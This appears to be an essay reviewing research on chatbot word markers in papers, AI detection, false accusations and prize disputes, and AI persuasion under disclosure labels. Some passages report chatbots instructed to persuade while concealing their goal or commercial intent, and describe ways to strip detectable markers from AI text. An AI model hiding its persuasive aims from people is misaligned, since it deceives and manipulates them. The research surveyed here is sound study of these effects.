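Biomedical journals show something similar, though less clearly. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier version of Kobak and colleagues' study, used data up to June 2024 and found "delves" at 28 times its expected rate and "underscores" at 10.9 times. With data for the whole year, "delves" was still at 28 times, but "underscores" had reached 13.8. If both halves of the year had equal numbers of abstracts, "underscores" rose to nearly 17 times its expected rate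 in the second half, while "delves" stopped growing. Journals often publish a paper months after its authors wrote it, so any decline should appear there later than on arXiv.

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers, about 115 million words, published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate", "realm", "showcase" and "unveil" also rose and then fell. But "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026, and "enhance", "emphasize" and "nuance" stayed common.

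These words come from a published list of 17 markers. By 2024, 11 of the 17 had more than doubled compared with 2021 and 2022, while five ordinary connecting words stayed level or became slightly rarer. By 2026, only six of the 17 were at more than double their old rate. Kosch and colleagues also say that seven of the original 11 had dropped below their old rate. If both counts are right, at least two of the six had not yet doubled in 2024. The drop in "delve" from 0.07 to 0.06 is not meaningful, since these rates correspond to roughly 40 uses in 2022 and 110 in the much larger 2026 edition.

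The growing number of CHI papers about language models, some of which quote chatbots, can't explain the peak. In 2024, papers that didn't mention language models in their abstract or introduction used "delve" 0.59 times per 10,000 words, not far below the 0.76 in papers that did. They used "showcase" at a higher rate than the papers that mentioned language models.

Authors submitted the 2024 papers in September 2023, half a year before "delve" became notorious, so few of them had any reason to delete it. If the conference kept to the same calendar, authors submitted the 2026 papers in September 2025, after both writers and models had had plenty of time to change.

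### Did authors delete the words, or did models stop using them?

Geng and Trotta think authors were responsible for the decline of "delve". Leiter and colleagues, who had also noticed the decline, attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began in April, and that a new model would have taken some time to affect published abstracts.

An experiment in the same paper supports the researchers' explanation, although they ran it for another purpose. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from the GPT-4o family, to revise real abstracts, and the revisions contained more of the notorious words than the originals. So at least one model in the family that had supposedly stopped using these words was still adding them. This doesn't prove that the full GPT-4o did the same. The argument from timing isn't conclusive either, because a company can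 change the model behind its chatbot without renaming it. But for spring 2024, a change in authors' behaviour is a better explanation than a change in the model.

Kosch and colleagues suggest that "delve" became rarer because the models people used by 2026 no longer produced it, while authors kept relying on models. They argue that if authors had been avoiding words with a bad reputation, all the listed words would have become rarer, but only some did.

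The survival of "underscore" is weak evidence for this, because authors may also be selective about which marker words they remove. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) counted 12 marker words in 2.4 million open-access papers. The share containing "underscore" rose from about 3% in 2022 to nearly 30% in 2025, and the share using it at least six times rose from 0.013% to 1.37%. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that authors keep the word because "these findings underscore the importance of" sounds normal in a paper. They think authors are more likely to replace "delve" and "showcase", which sound less academic. They don't test this, and they also mention that a model may itself avoid "delve" in text for a journal.

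A formula makes it clear why counting words in published papers can't settle the question. Suppose that a share *s* of the text comes from chatbots, that people use a word at rate *h* and chatbots at rate *m*, and that authors keep a share *k* of the chatbot's uses. Then

published rate = (1 − s) × h + s × m × k

The chatbot's habit and the author's editing appear only as the product *m* × *k*, the rate at which the word survives in AI-written text. For illustration, the table assumes that chatbots wrote 20% of the text in CHI papers in 2024 and 60% in 2026, and that people kept using each word at its 2022 rate. Its last two columns are calculated from the formula, and all its figures are uses per 10,000 words.

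| Word | Published, 2022 | Published, 2024 | Published, 2026 | Surviving in AI text, 2024 | Surviving in AI text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

For "delve", the product of how often chatbots use the word and the share of those uses that authors keep fell by 98%. This could have happened because chatbots used it 98% less often, because authors deleted 98% of its uses, or because chatbots used it about 86% less often and authors deleted about 86% of the remaining uses.

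On these assumptions, "underscore" became nearly half as common in AI-written text. Papers as a whole still used it more, because there was three times as much AI-written text. A word whose overall use is rising may be one that authors or developers have already started to suppress. This depends on the invented shares, though. If chatbots had written half the text in both years, the word would have become more common in AI text as well.

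### Evidence that could separate them

The most direct way to measure *m* alone would be to run dated versions of the models on the same papers and count the words before any author edits the output. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this for "rather than" and found a large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Economist* found that the chatbots of July 2026 no longer used "delve", so changes in the models very likely account for much of the word's absence from recent papers. Explaining its fall in 2024 would require testing the models that authors were using that spring, including any unannounced updates.

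If authors shared their chat histories, researchers could also compare drafts with published versions, counting how often the chatbot wrote "delve" and how often the word remained in the final text. But the authors who volunteered would probably not be the ones who most want to hide their use of AI.

A comparison between countries, using existing data, could test whether "delve" declined because authors deleted it or because the models changed. Kobak and colleagues found a surplus of around 5% for abstracts from the United Kingdom and Australia, and around 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. They point out that native speakers may use chatbots just as often but be better at noticing and removing words that sound odd. If authors' deletions caused the decline, the word should have disappeared sooner from AI-assisted papers by native speakers. If a change in the models caused it,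 the word should have declined about equally fast wherever people used the same models.

People who never use chatbots could help too. Some of them may have stopped using "delve" to avoid suspicion, and a new model can't have caused a change in text written without one. Researchers would have to find enough of these people, which gets harder every year if Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate is roughly right.

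The evidence so far fits an account in which authors began removing the notorious words in spring 2024 and later models largely stopped producing them. The two changes may have overlapped throughout. An author who tells a chatbot to avoid "delve" also changes the model's output, and readers can't tell from published papers whether the author or the developer caused the change.

### The rise of dashes at CHI

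The use of dashes suggests that authors don't remove every marker that becomes notorious. Kosch and colleagues counted dashes between words in CHI papers. The rate stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 words until 2025, then rose from 1.21 to 2.08 in 2026.

Typesetting can produce false trends in dashes. In the older volumes, which exist only as scans, the software sometimes recognised an em dash and sometimes recorded two hyphens, so the number of em dashes drops to zero in years when authors wrote no differently. Kosch and colleagues therefore counted all forms of a dash between words together. When the volumes changed from scans to digital files in 2001, the mix of characters changed completely but the total hardly changed. The total rose in 2026, so a switch from one character to another can't explain that rise.

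The delay between writing and publication makes the rise less puzzling. In September 2025, when authors presumably submitted these papers, the dash's bad reputation was still fairly new. The essay Wikipedia's volunteers wrote around May 2025 didn't mention dashes. The models of the time also used them heavily. By Druck's figures, GPT-5 used em dashes at about 2.4 times the human rate in web articles. If it did the same in papers and authors removed none, chatbots would have had to write about half of the text to raise the rate from 1.21 to 2.08. This estimate is rough, because papers aren't web articles and some of the text from 2025 was already AI-written.

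The evidence for the increase also comes from only one edition of one conference. Kosch and colleagues regard their 2026 figures as provisional, and they noticed that en dashes, which usually mark ranges of numbers, had roughly doubled as well. A change in writing style shouldn't affect number ranges, so the production of the volume may have contributed. If dashes become rarer in later editions, the cause will again be hard to identify, because the newest models use few of them and more authors now know of their reputation as a sign of AI writing.

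### Words that nobody thinks to remove

Writers can delete "delve" because they notice it, but few notice how often they write "is". Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" kept becoming rarer in arXiv abstracts through 2024, while the well-known markers began to decline after their earlier rise. They conclude that common words are a better measure of how much AI has affected a large body of text.

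Holzwarth and colleagues' figures also suggest that the use of rare marker words hasn't grown as fast as AI use. Kobak and colleagues' 291 rare words gave a surplus of 13.6 percentage points for 2024. The 200 rarest words on Holzwarth and colleagues' list gave a minimum of 11% for abstracts in December 2025, when chatbots were more widely used. The list that gave the highest reliable minimum, 68%, included more common words. Rare words always give a lower minimum, since many AI-assisted abstracts contain none of them. The comparison between the two studies is loose because their lists and databases differ.

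Kosch and colleagues tested whether small grammatical words alone can date a paper. They gave a statistical model the frequencies of 157 of these words, such as "of" and "while", in papers from 2021 to 2026. Given one random paper from before 2024 and one from 2024 or later, the model identified the later one 86% of the time. To check that the method didn't find a difference in every period, they repeated the test with papers from 2011 to 2016, divided at 2014, and the model was right only 58% of the time.

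Papers from 2024 onwards use "across", "into" and "beyond" more, and "of", "a" and "is" less. Kosch and colleagues think this is because authors now pack more into a noun phrase, writing "user interface adaptation" where they might once have written "adaptation of the user interface". The decline in "is" matches what Geng and Trotta saw on arXiv. Average word length was also 5% higher in the 2024 to 2026 editions than in the 2021 to 2023 editions, the largest such change in the conference's history.

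Unlike "delve", these features didn't become less common in 2026, which would make sense if nobody was trying to hide them. But chatbots can't be the whole explanation. Words began getting longer in the 2021 edition, for which authors submitted their papers in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. CHI also abolished its page limit for that edition, and the conference has more than doubled in size since then, so many of the recent authors are new. Kosch and colleagues believe that language models sped up a change already under way.

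### Telling a chatbot to avoid the signs

A user who knows the signs can ask the chatbot to leave them out. In a second version of their experiment, Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing" when revising an abstract. The words appeared less often than in revisions made without the instruction, but they didn't disappear. A ban on four words doesn't cover sentence structure or the many other words a model favours, so a reader who relies on those would have just as much evidence as before.

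Wikipedia's public guide covers many signs of AI writing, and people have built tools that give it to a chatbot as a list of things to avoid. These tools cover only the signs that Wikipedia's editors have noticed, mostly in text from earlier models. The model may also replace an old marker with a new one, as o1-pro did with titles such as "Dr." in Russell and colleagues' tests.

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books changes its writing more thoroughly than a list of signs to avoid can. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked readers to compare imitations of well-known authors by trained writers and by chatbots. Expert readers clearly preferred the human passages when the chatbots had received only instructions and examples, but tended to prefer ChatGPT's passages after the researchers fine-tuned it on each author's work. Liking a passage is different from believing that a person wrote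 it, as the experiments with poetry showed. But a list of signs compiled from a chatbot's usual answers may not describe a model fine-tuned on one novelist's work.

### Writing under a warning

People who use a chatbot for an essay may take more care if they think somebody will check. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested this with 21 people, mostly graduates from his own network. Each wrote one opinion piece supporting remote work and one opposing it, with Claude available for help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI-detection tool would analyse their text and that the study would record the score, while the other nine saw no notice. The notice didn't explain what such a tool looks for, and a high score had no consequences.

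On average, people who saw the warning sent the chatbot slightly more messages per text than those who didn't (3.0 compared with 2.4) and spent about two minutes longer on each text. But several of them ignored the chatbot entirely, which Tabach says nobody in the other group did.

Most people in both groups changed very little of what the chatbot gave them. Tabach measured the overlap between each text and the chatbot's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the writer pasted an answer unchanged. The median was 0.95 with the warning and 0.98 without it. This gives a little evidence about how much authors edit, although researchers publishing under their own names presumably take more care than volunteers in an experiment.

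In the second part of the study, 251 other people judged pairs of these texts, one from each group, that argued the same side. They had to say which text a person had written, and didn't know that both writers could have used a chatbot. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time. Tabach calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

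He also compared the two groups' texts on features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, pronouns and contractions, and found no clear difference. He concludes from this that the judges noticed something these measurements don't capture.

The statistics don't support so much confidence. The calculation treats 1,999 judgements as independent, but they concern only 41 texts by 21 people. If one warned writer has a natural style, that writer's texts will keep winning however many judges take part. One person in the warned group never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose that person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those texts, the warned group's share falls to 52.1%. Even if all the judgements were independent, a result that close to 50% would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

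There is still slight evidence of a wider effect. Judges chose 15 of the 23 texts by warned writers more than half the time, but only 5 of the 18 by the others. If the effect is real, it may be partly because some people who expect a check write the text themselves, and readers can sometimes tell.

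## What suspicion does to trust, persuasion and the wrongly accused

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI persuasion might be self-limiting if people came to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. Experiments so far give this idea little support. Readers also suspect some people of using AI when they wrote every word themselves.

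### From recognition to resistance

The theory behind this idea comes from research on advertising. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that people learn what sellers want and which methods they use. People use this *persuasion knowledge* to cope with sales attempts and to judge both the product and the seller. For example, a shopper who has learned that "only two left" is often a sales trick may read it as pressure rather than information about the stock.

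*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises the theory that people who recognise a tactic reinterpret the message, and that a warning in advance can make them mentally argue against it and resist. But people don't always resist a tactic they recognise, and a shopper may notice a sales trick and still buy the shoes.

For this to limit AI persuasion, readers must recognise that AI wrote a message, and the recognition must then weaken the message's effect on them. If a share *r* of readers recognise the source, and recognising it removes a share *d* of the effect, then

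average effect = full effect × (1 − r × d)

If half the readers recognise the source and recognition cuts the effect on them by 40%, the average effect falls by 20%. If recognition changes nobody's response, *d* is zero and the average effect stays the same however many readers recognise chatbot prose.

Ordinary readers' low accuracy already limits *r*. To measure *d*, researchers can simply tell people who wrote a message.

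### Telling people that AI wrote it

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more.

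Of the people told that an AI model wrote the argument, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those told that a human wrote it. But 31% of the people given no label already thought AI had written the argument, so comparing them with the AI-label group understates the effect of believing that it did. The human-label group provides a clearer comparison. Persuasion was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, and 1.82 points lower among people who believed their label. Chance could explain either difference, but the data are also compatible with a penalty of two or three points. Among older participants, the difference was 3.13 points and statistically significant.

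Few people have firm opinions on the four policies, and the arguments were factual. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might do more harm to an AI message that imitated a personal human appeal.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, but participants saw different notices:

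| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The "AI-generated" label added almost no information, because 98 to 99% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore provides no comparison between people who recognised the AI and people who didn't, but it does show that people's views still moved by 12 or 13 points when they knew they were talking to a chatbot.

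Showing people the instructions halved the effect. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, though they weren't significantly angrier. Friestad and Wright's theory would lead us to expect this, because it concerns goals and tactics. The instructions revealed the chatbot's goals and tactics, while the label named only the source.

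Like the label, the markers of chatbot prose don't show who asked for a text or why, even when a reader who notices "this matters" and "dependable" correctly concludes that Claude wrote it.

The notice that included the instructions revealed the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal together, so we can't tell which part people reacted to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a campaign could lie about its instructions.

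People seldom recognise a chatbot's tactics without help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted particular products, and only 22.3% of participants reported noticing a bias. That fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. Most of those who noticed could name the product. Participants largely kept their choices after the researchers revealed the persuasion.

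Even people who recognise a tactic may not resist it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that participants noticed, unprompted, that an AI was adapting its advice to them, but the advice still changed how they ranked their options. The paper's exploratory results suggest that knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about the tactic.

### Labels and ratings

Labelling a text as AI-generated often lowers people's opinion of it or its author. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI than from a person. In another experiment, people disliked GPT-3's vaccine messages when they thought the messages came from AI and not from a health authority. Dibia summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use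 of AI reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it.

People can call an argument unpersuasive and still be moved by it. In one experiment in the survey, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it. A reader annoyed by chatbots' constant "rather than" may think less of the author and still accept the argument. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading because earlier research had found that ratings of political messages don't reliably predict how much the messages persuade.

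The effect on trust also depends on the setting. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which disclosure slightly improved the trustworthiness of news that a language model had modified. According to Dibia, readers trust texts less when they believe that some are AI-generated and others are not, a pattern called the Replicant Effect. On a site like Amazon, readers can therefore come to distrust people's own writing too, because they can't tell which texts are AI-generated.

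### AI against expert persuaders

If recognising AI made people much harder to persuade, an easily recognised chatbot should struggle to persuade as well as a skilled human. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI model or a person argued for one of ten British policies.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a non-political chat. AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people.

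The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The debaters had written replies of about 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

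In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They didn't ask them to guess either, because most took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. Many participants must have known anyway, since a partner who produces 300 words in a second is hard to mistake for a person. Participants did rate how human-like their partner seemed. The slowed-down AI scored 7.5 points higher on this than the fast one but was 4.2 points less persuasive. If seeming human helps at all, the benefit was smaller than the loss from making fewer claims.

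These results are evidence against the idea that recognition strongly limits persuasion, although the study didn't test the idea directly. Most of the effect also faded on its own. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

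### Recognising a style and recognising a falsehood

Someone who recognises chatbot prose perfectly may still not know whether a text is true. For example, a reader can recognise the style of the invented sentence "Completed in 1974, the bridge stands as a testament to the town's enduring spirit" by comparing it with other chatbot prose. But if the bridge was actually completed in 1984, the wording doesn't reveal the mistake, and the reader has to check the date against a source.

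Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were, and seemed about equally persuasive.

Knowing that AI made a claim doesn't help much in judging whether it's true, either. Some of the models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders on average, and others were far less accurate. A reader who rejected everything written in a chatbot's style would therefore miss many true claims and still believe false ones made by people.

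Some signs, such as an invented source, suggest both that a chatbot wrote the passage and that the claim the source supports needs checking. The word "tapestry" and em dashes can only help identify chatbot writing.

### How often an accusation is right

For an honest writer, the damage begins when a reader calls the text AI-generated. How often such accusations are right depends on the judge's error rates and on the base rate, the share of the texts that are AI-written:

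share of accusations that are right = b × t ÷ [b × t + (1 − b) × f]

Here *b* is the base rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The table uses the average rates from the first round of Russell and colleagues' tests:

| Judge | 1% of texts AI-written | 10% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users (*t* = 92.7%, *f* = 4.0%) | 19% | 72% | 96% |
| Others (*t* = 56.7%, *f* = 51.7%) | 1% | 11% | 52% |

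Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written. A frequent user with average rates would correctly accuse 93 of them and wrongly accuse 36 of the 900 human writers. One of the other readers would correctly accuse 57 and wrongly accuse 465. Only 11% of that reader's accusations would be right, compared with 10% if they accused people at random.

Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* includes the claim that an expert chatbot user who tags ten pages as AI-generated has "probably falsely accused one editor". WikiProject AI Cleanup has removed that claim from its list of signs of AI writing.

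With frequent users' rates and a base rate of 10%, the expert should expect to have falsely accused nearly three editors. With a base rate of 50%, the number falls to about 0.4. The guide's figure of one in ten would be right if correct accusations outnumbered false ones nine to one:

b × 0.927 = 9 × (1 − b) × 0.04

which gives a base rate of about 28%. The inference could therefore be correct for some editors, but only by coincidence.

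Other advice in the same guide raises the base rate. Editors can search for phrases such as "stands as a testament", then check when somebody added the text and discard anything from before 2023. The guide warns that these older matches are surprisingly common. Suppose a search finds 10 AI-written pages and 90 human-written ones, and the date check removes 60 of the human ones. The base rate rises from 10% to 25%, and the share of accusations that are correct rises from 72% to 89%. This assumes that the false positive rate stays at 4%, which may be optimistic, because human pages that contain "stands as a testament" look more AI-generated than most human pages.

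Even a low false positive rate adds up for someone who writes a lot. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of human texts and the errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays without AI has a 56% chance of being falsely accused at least once. If the errors come from the student's style, they aren't independent, and a few students would be accused repeatedly while most would never be accused.

### Nike's em dash

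Nike's post about Jannik Sinner on 17 May 2026 ended with "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." An X user called this a "GPT AI-ism", and others joined in. Daniel John defended the dash in Creative Bloq's *Has the war on AI writing gone too far?* (2026), pointing out that authors have used it for centuries. He complained that people now suspect anything polished or even properly punctuated.

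John treats the dash as the only evidence against Nike, but the sentence also contains a corrective contrast ("isn't just history"), which was probably better evidence. In *The Economist*'s July 2026 comparison, which Hindustan Times reprinted, ChatGPT and Claude both used such contrasts more than people did, while only Claude used more dashes.

The phrase "isn't just X" is still weak evidence that a chatbot wrote the post. The newspaper compared chatbot prose with journalism and novels, not advertising, and advertisers used contrasts and puns in slogans long before ChatGPT. The phrase could be about as common in adverts written by people as in those written by chatbots. Neither John nor Drucker establishes who wrote the post.

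### Two literary prizes

Both sides had stronger evidence in the dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. On 12 May, the literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove'* (2026), the researcher Nabeel Qureshi argued that the story's sentences read like a machine's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the story through the AI detector Pangram and announced that a "100% AI generated story" had won. Pangram also rated John Edward DeMicoli's story as fully AI-generated and Sharon Aruparayil's as partly so, which Aruparayil denied.

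Nazir also denied the accusation. He said a chronic health condition makes long sessions at a desk difficult, so he dictates nearly everything into his phone and then edits it lightly with the keyboard. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), he argued that detectors wrongly flag highly polished human prose.

Some of the readers' evidence was thin. Critics pointed to Nazir's dashes and his "not this, but that" constructions. Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or 8.3 per 1,000. That is about two and a half times the rate in the eight published essays that Freeburg counted, and close to the rate in Claude Opus 4.6's essays. But eight essays can't show how much dash use varies among short-story writers.

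Many critics also confused who or what wrote the story with whether it was good. The novelist Marlon James asked people to forget about AI and consider that a story with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink" had won. The scholar James O'Sullivan treated the two questions separately. He thought the story had several patterns common in the writing of current language models, such as denying one thing to set up a revelation about another, but added that Nazir may well have written it, since formulaic fiction has won awards before.

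Pangram's results on earlier winners are more informative. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Pangram also processed every winning story since 2012, without the writers' express permission. According to Scroll.in, a research scientist at Pangram said that none from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. At five winners a year, that is about 65 stories. A program that wrongly flagged 4.5% of such stories would have a 5% chance of clearing all 65. Pangram therefore seems to rarely flag this kind of fiction wrongly, unless it was trained on those same stories. The results are less reassuring for a writer with an unusual method, such as dictation.

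Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, also asked Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Critics ridiculed this check. Desai and colleagues later found that newer versions of Claude are good at such judgements, but a single answer from a chatbot with an unknown error rate is weak evidence.

Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, says that the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It avoided detection software because of concerns about ownership and consent. The Foundation concluded that the winners hadn't used AI to write their stories. Drafts are better evidence about one story than a program's average error rate, but Farook doesn't describe what these drafts contained, so outsiders can't judge how convincing they were.

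Nazir won the overall prize of £5,000 on 30 June. By then, Granta had ended its 14-year partnership with the Foundation, citing its own "editorial integrity", according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026). The Foundation later delayed opening the 2027 competition until January so that it could review the rules, as The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports.

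In October, Vauhini Vara alleged in The Atlantic that AI may have written "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. The Caine Prize interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and hired an independent forensic investigator to examine the files. The prize reported four Word drafts and up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. It found no evidence of generative AI and confirmed the award in November. This account is more specific than the Foundation's, though outsiders still have to trust the prize's summary of the files.

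Both reviews relied on a record of the writing process. Writers who keep drafts can use them to defend themselves, but those who type over a single file may have no such evidence, even if they never used a chatbot.

### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

The prizes attracted attention because of the money and prestige involved. Dibia's September 2026 study shows how readers make such accusations unprompted in ordinary life. He collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to find those in which the reviewer suspected the author of using AI.

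It flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in the other seven categories. Books about generative AI may well contain more AI text, but their subject also seems to influence readers. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about history, gardening and self-help. These groups of books differ in other ways too, so the topic may not explain the whole gap.

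On closer inspection, two of the 38 reviews made no accusation of AI use. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence, eight relied mainly on prose style and seven on shallow content. Only seven relied mainly on visible AI output or an author who didn't seem to exist.

At least two of the accusations were certainly wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before any chatbot could have written them. One reader said the text read as if the author had copied it from ChatGPT. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" has become a general complaint about formulaic writing. Some accusations against the newer books must also be false, but nobody can identify those by date.

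Dibia gives more weight to an accusation when several buyers make it independently and cite concrete evidence. Four of the 78 books met that standard. Agreement alone isn't enough, because readers who dislike the same formulaic prose will make the same mistaken accusation.

Suspicion didn't visibly hurt the accused books. Their median position on Amazon's bestseller lists was 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most-accused book had a 4.1-star average, although half of its 18 most helpful critical reviews said AI had written it. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so a book that suspicion had kept off the lists wouldn't appear in his data.

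### Second-language writers and speakers of African Englishes

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 900 honest writers each submit one text, and a judge wrongly flags 2% of the texts by 800 of them but 20% of the texts by a smaller group of 100. The judge would wrongly accuse 16 writers in the majority and 20 in the smaller group, for an average rate of 4%. If a tenth of the smaller group's texts were AI-written and the judge caught 92.7% of those, only about a third of the accusations against its members would be right.

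Software may treat second-language writers in this way. Kejera, citing Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls detectors unreliable and biased against people who don't write "standard" English. One plausible reason is that some programs, such as Binoculars, look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language may choose common words and familiar constructions. This explanation wouldn't necessarily apply to a program trained on examples of human and AI text, so we can't assume that different detectors share the same bias.

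Detection software can also change how people write. The writer of the Global Voices article heard about one case from a friend of a secondary school student in Trinidad. The student had said that her school runs coursework through a detector and sets a limit on the score. The detector flags her work if it is too perfect, so she adds deliberate mistakes, and her teachers take marks off for them. This is one second-hand account, but it describes a harm that error rates don't measure.

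Human readers make different mistakes from the software, and they don't all make the same ones. The readers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, which would count against a second-language writer. One of the Amazon reviewers similarly suggested that a book was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". Frequent chatbot users see errors as a sign of a human author, so they should be less likely to accuse someone because of faulty grammar. They may still accuse a second-language writer who has learned formal English and uses "crucial" and "testament".

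There is too little evidence to tell whether human readers wrongly accuse second-language writers more often than native speakers, or by how much. In the test of learners' essays that Milička and colleagues summarise, teachers couldn't tell the weaker essays from AI text, but this doesn't show that they would have done better with native speakers' essays. In the Global Voices article, the writer draws on her experience as an editor to list second-language writers, academics and people who write flowery sentences among those whose style overlaps with AI prose.

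Some second-language writers also use chatbots to translate or correct their own work. A judge who correctly detects the AI may still be wrong about who wrote the text. This mistake probably affects writers from some countries more than others, since Kobak and colleagues found a much larger surplus of marker words for some East Asian countries than for Britain and Australia.

Words that seem typical of chatbots may be ordinary in the formal writing of people who speak African Englishes. One theory, still unconfirmed, is that chatbots took words like "delve" from African English. To use invented numbers, suppose a phrase appears in 12 of 100 AI texts and 3 of 100 human texts overall, a likelihood ratio of 4. If people in a particular country used it in 10 of 100 texts, the ratio for them would be only 1.2, and a reader who didn't know this would greatly overestimate the evidence that one of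 them had used AI.

The Caine Prize case doesn't settle the matter either. The author faced a public accusation and a month-long review without any finding against him, but nothing in the prize's statement suggests that his variety of English caused the suspicion. To test for such a bias, researchers would have to take texts written before ChatGPT by Nigerian, Kenyan, British and American writers, match them by genre, and count how often readers and software flag each group's work as AI-generated.
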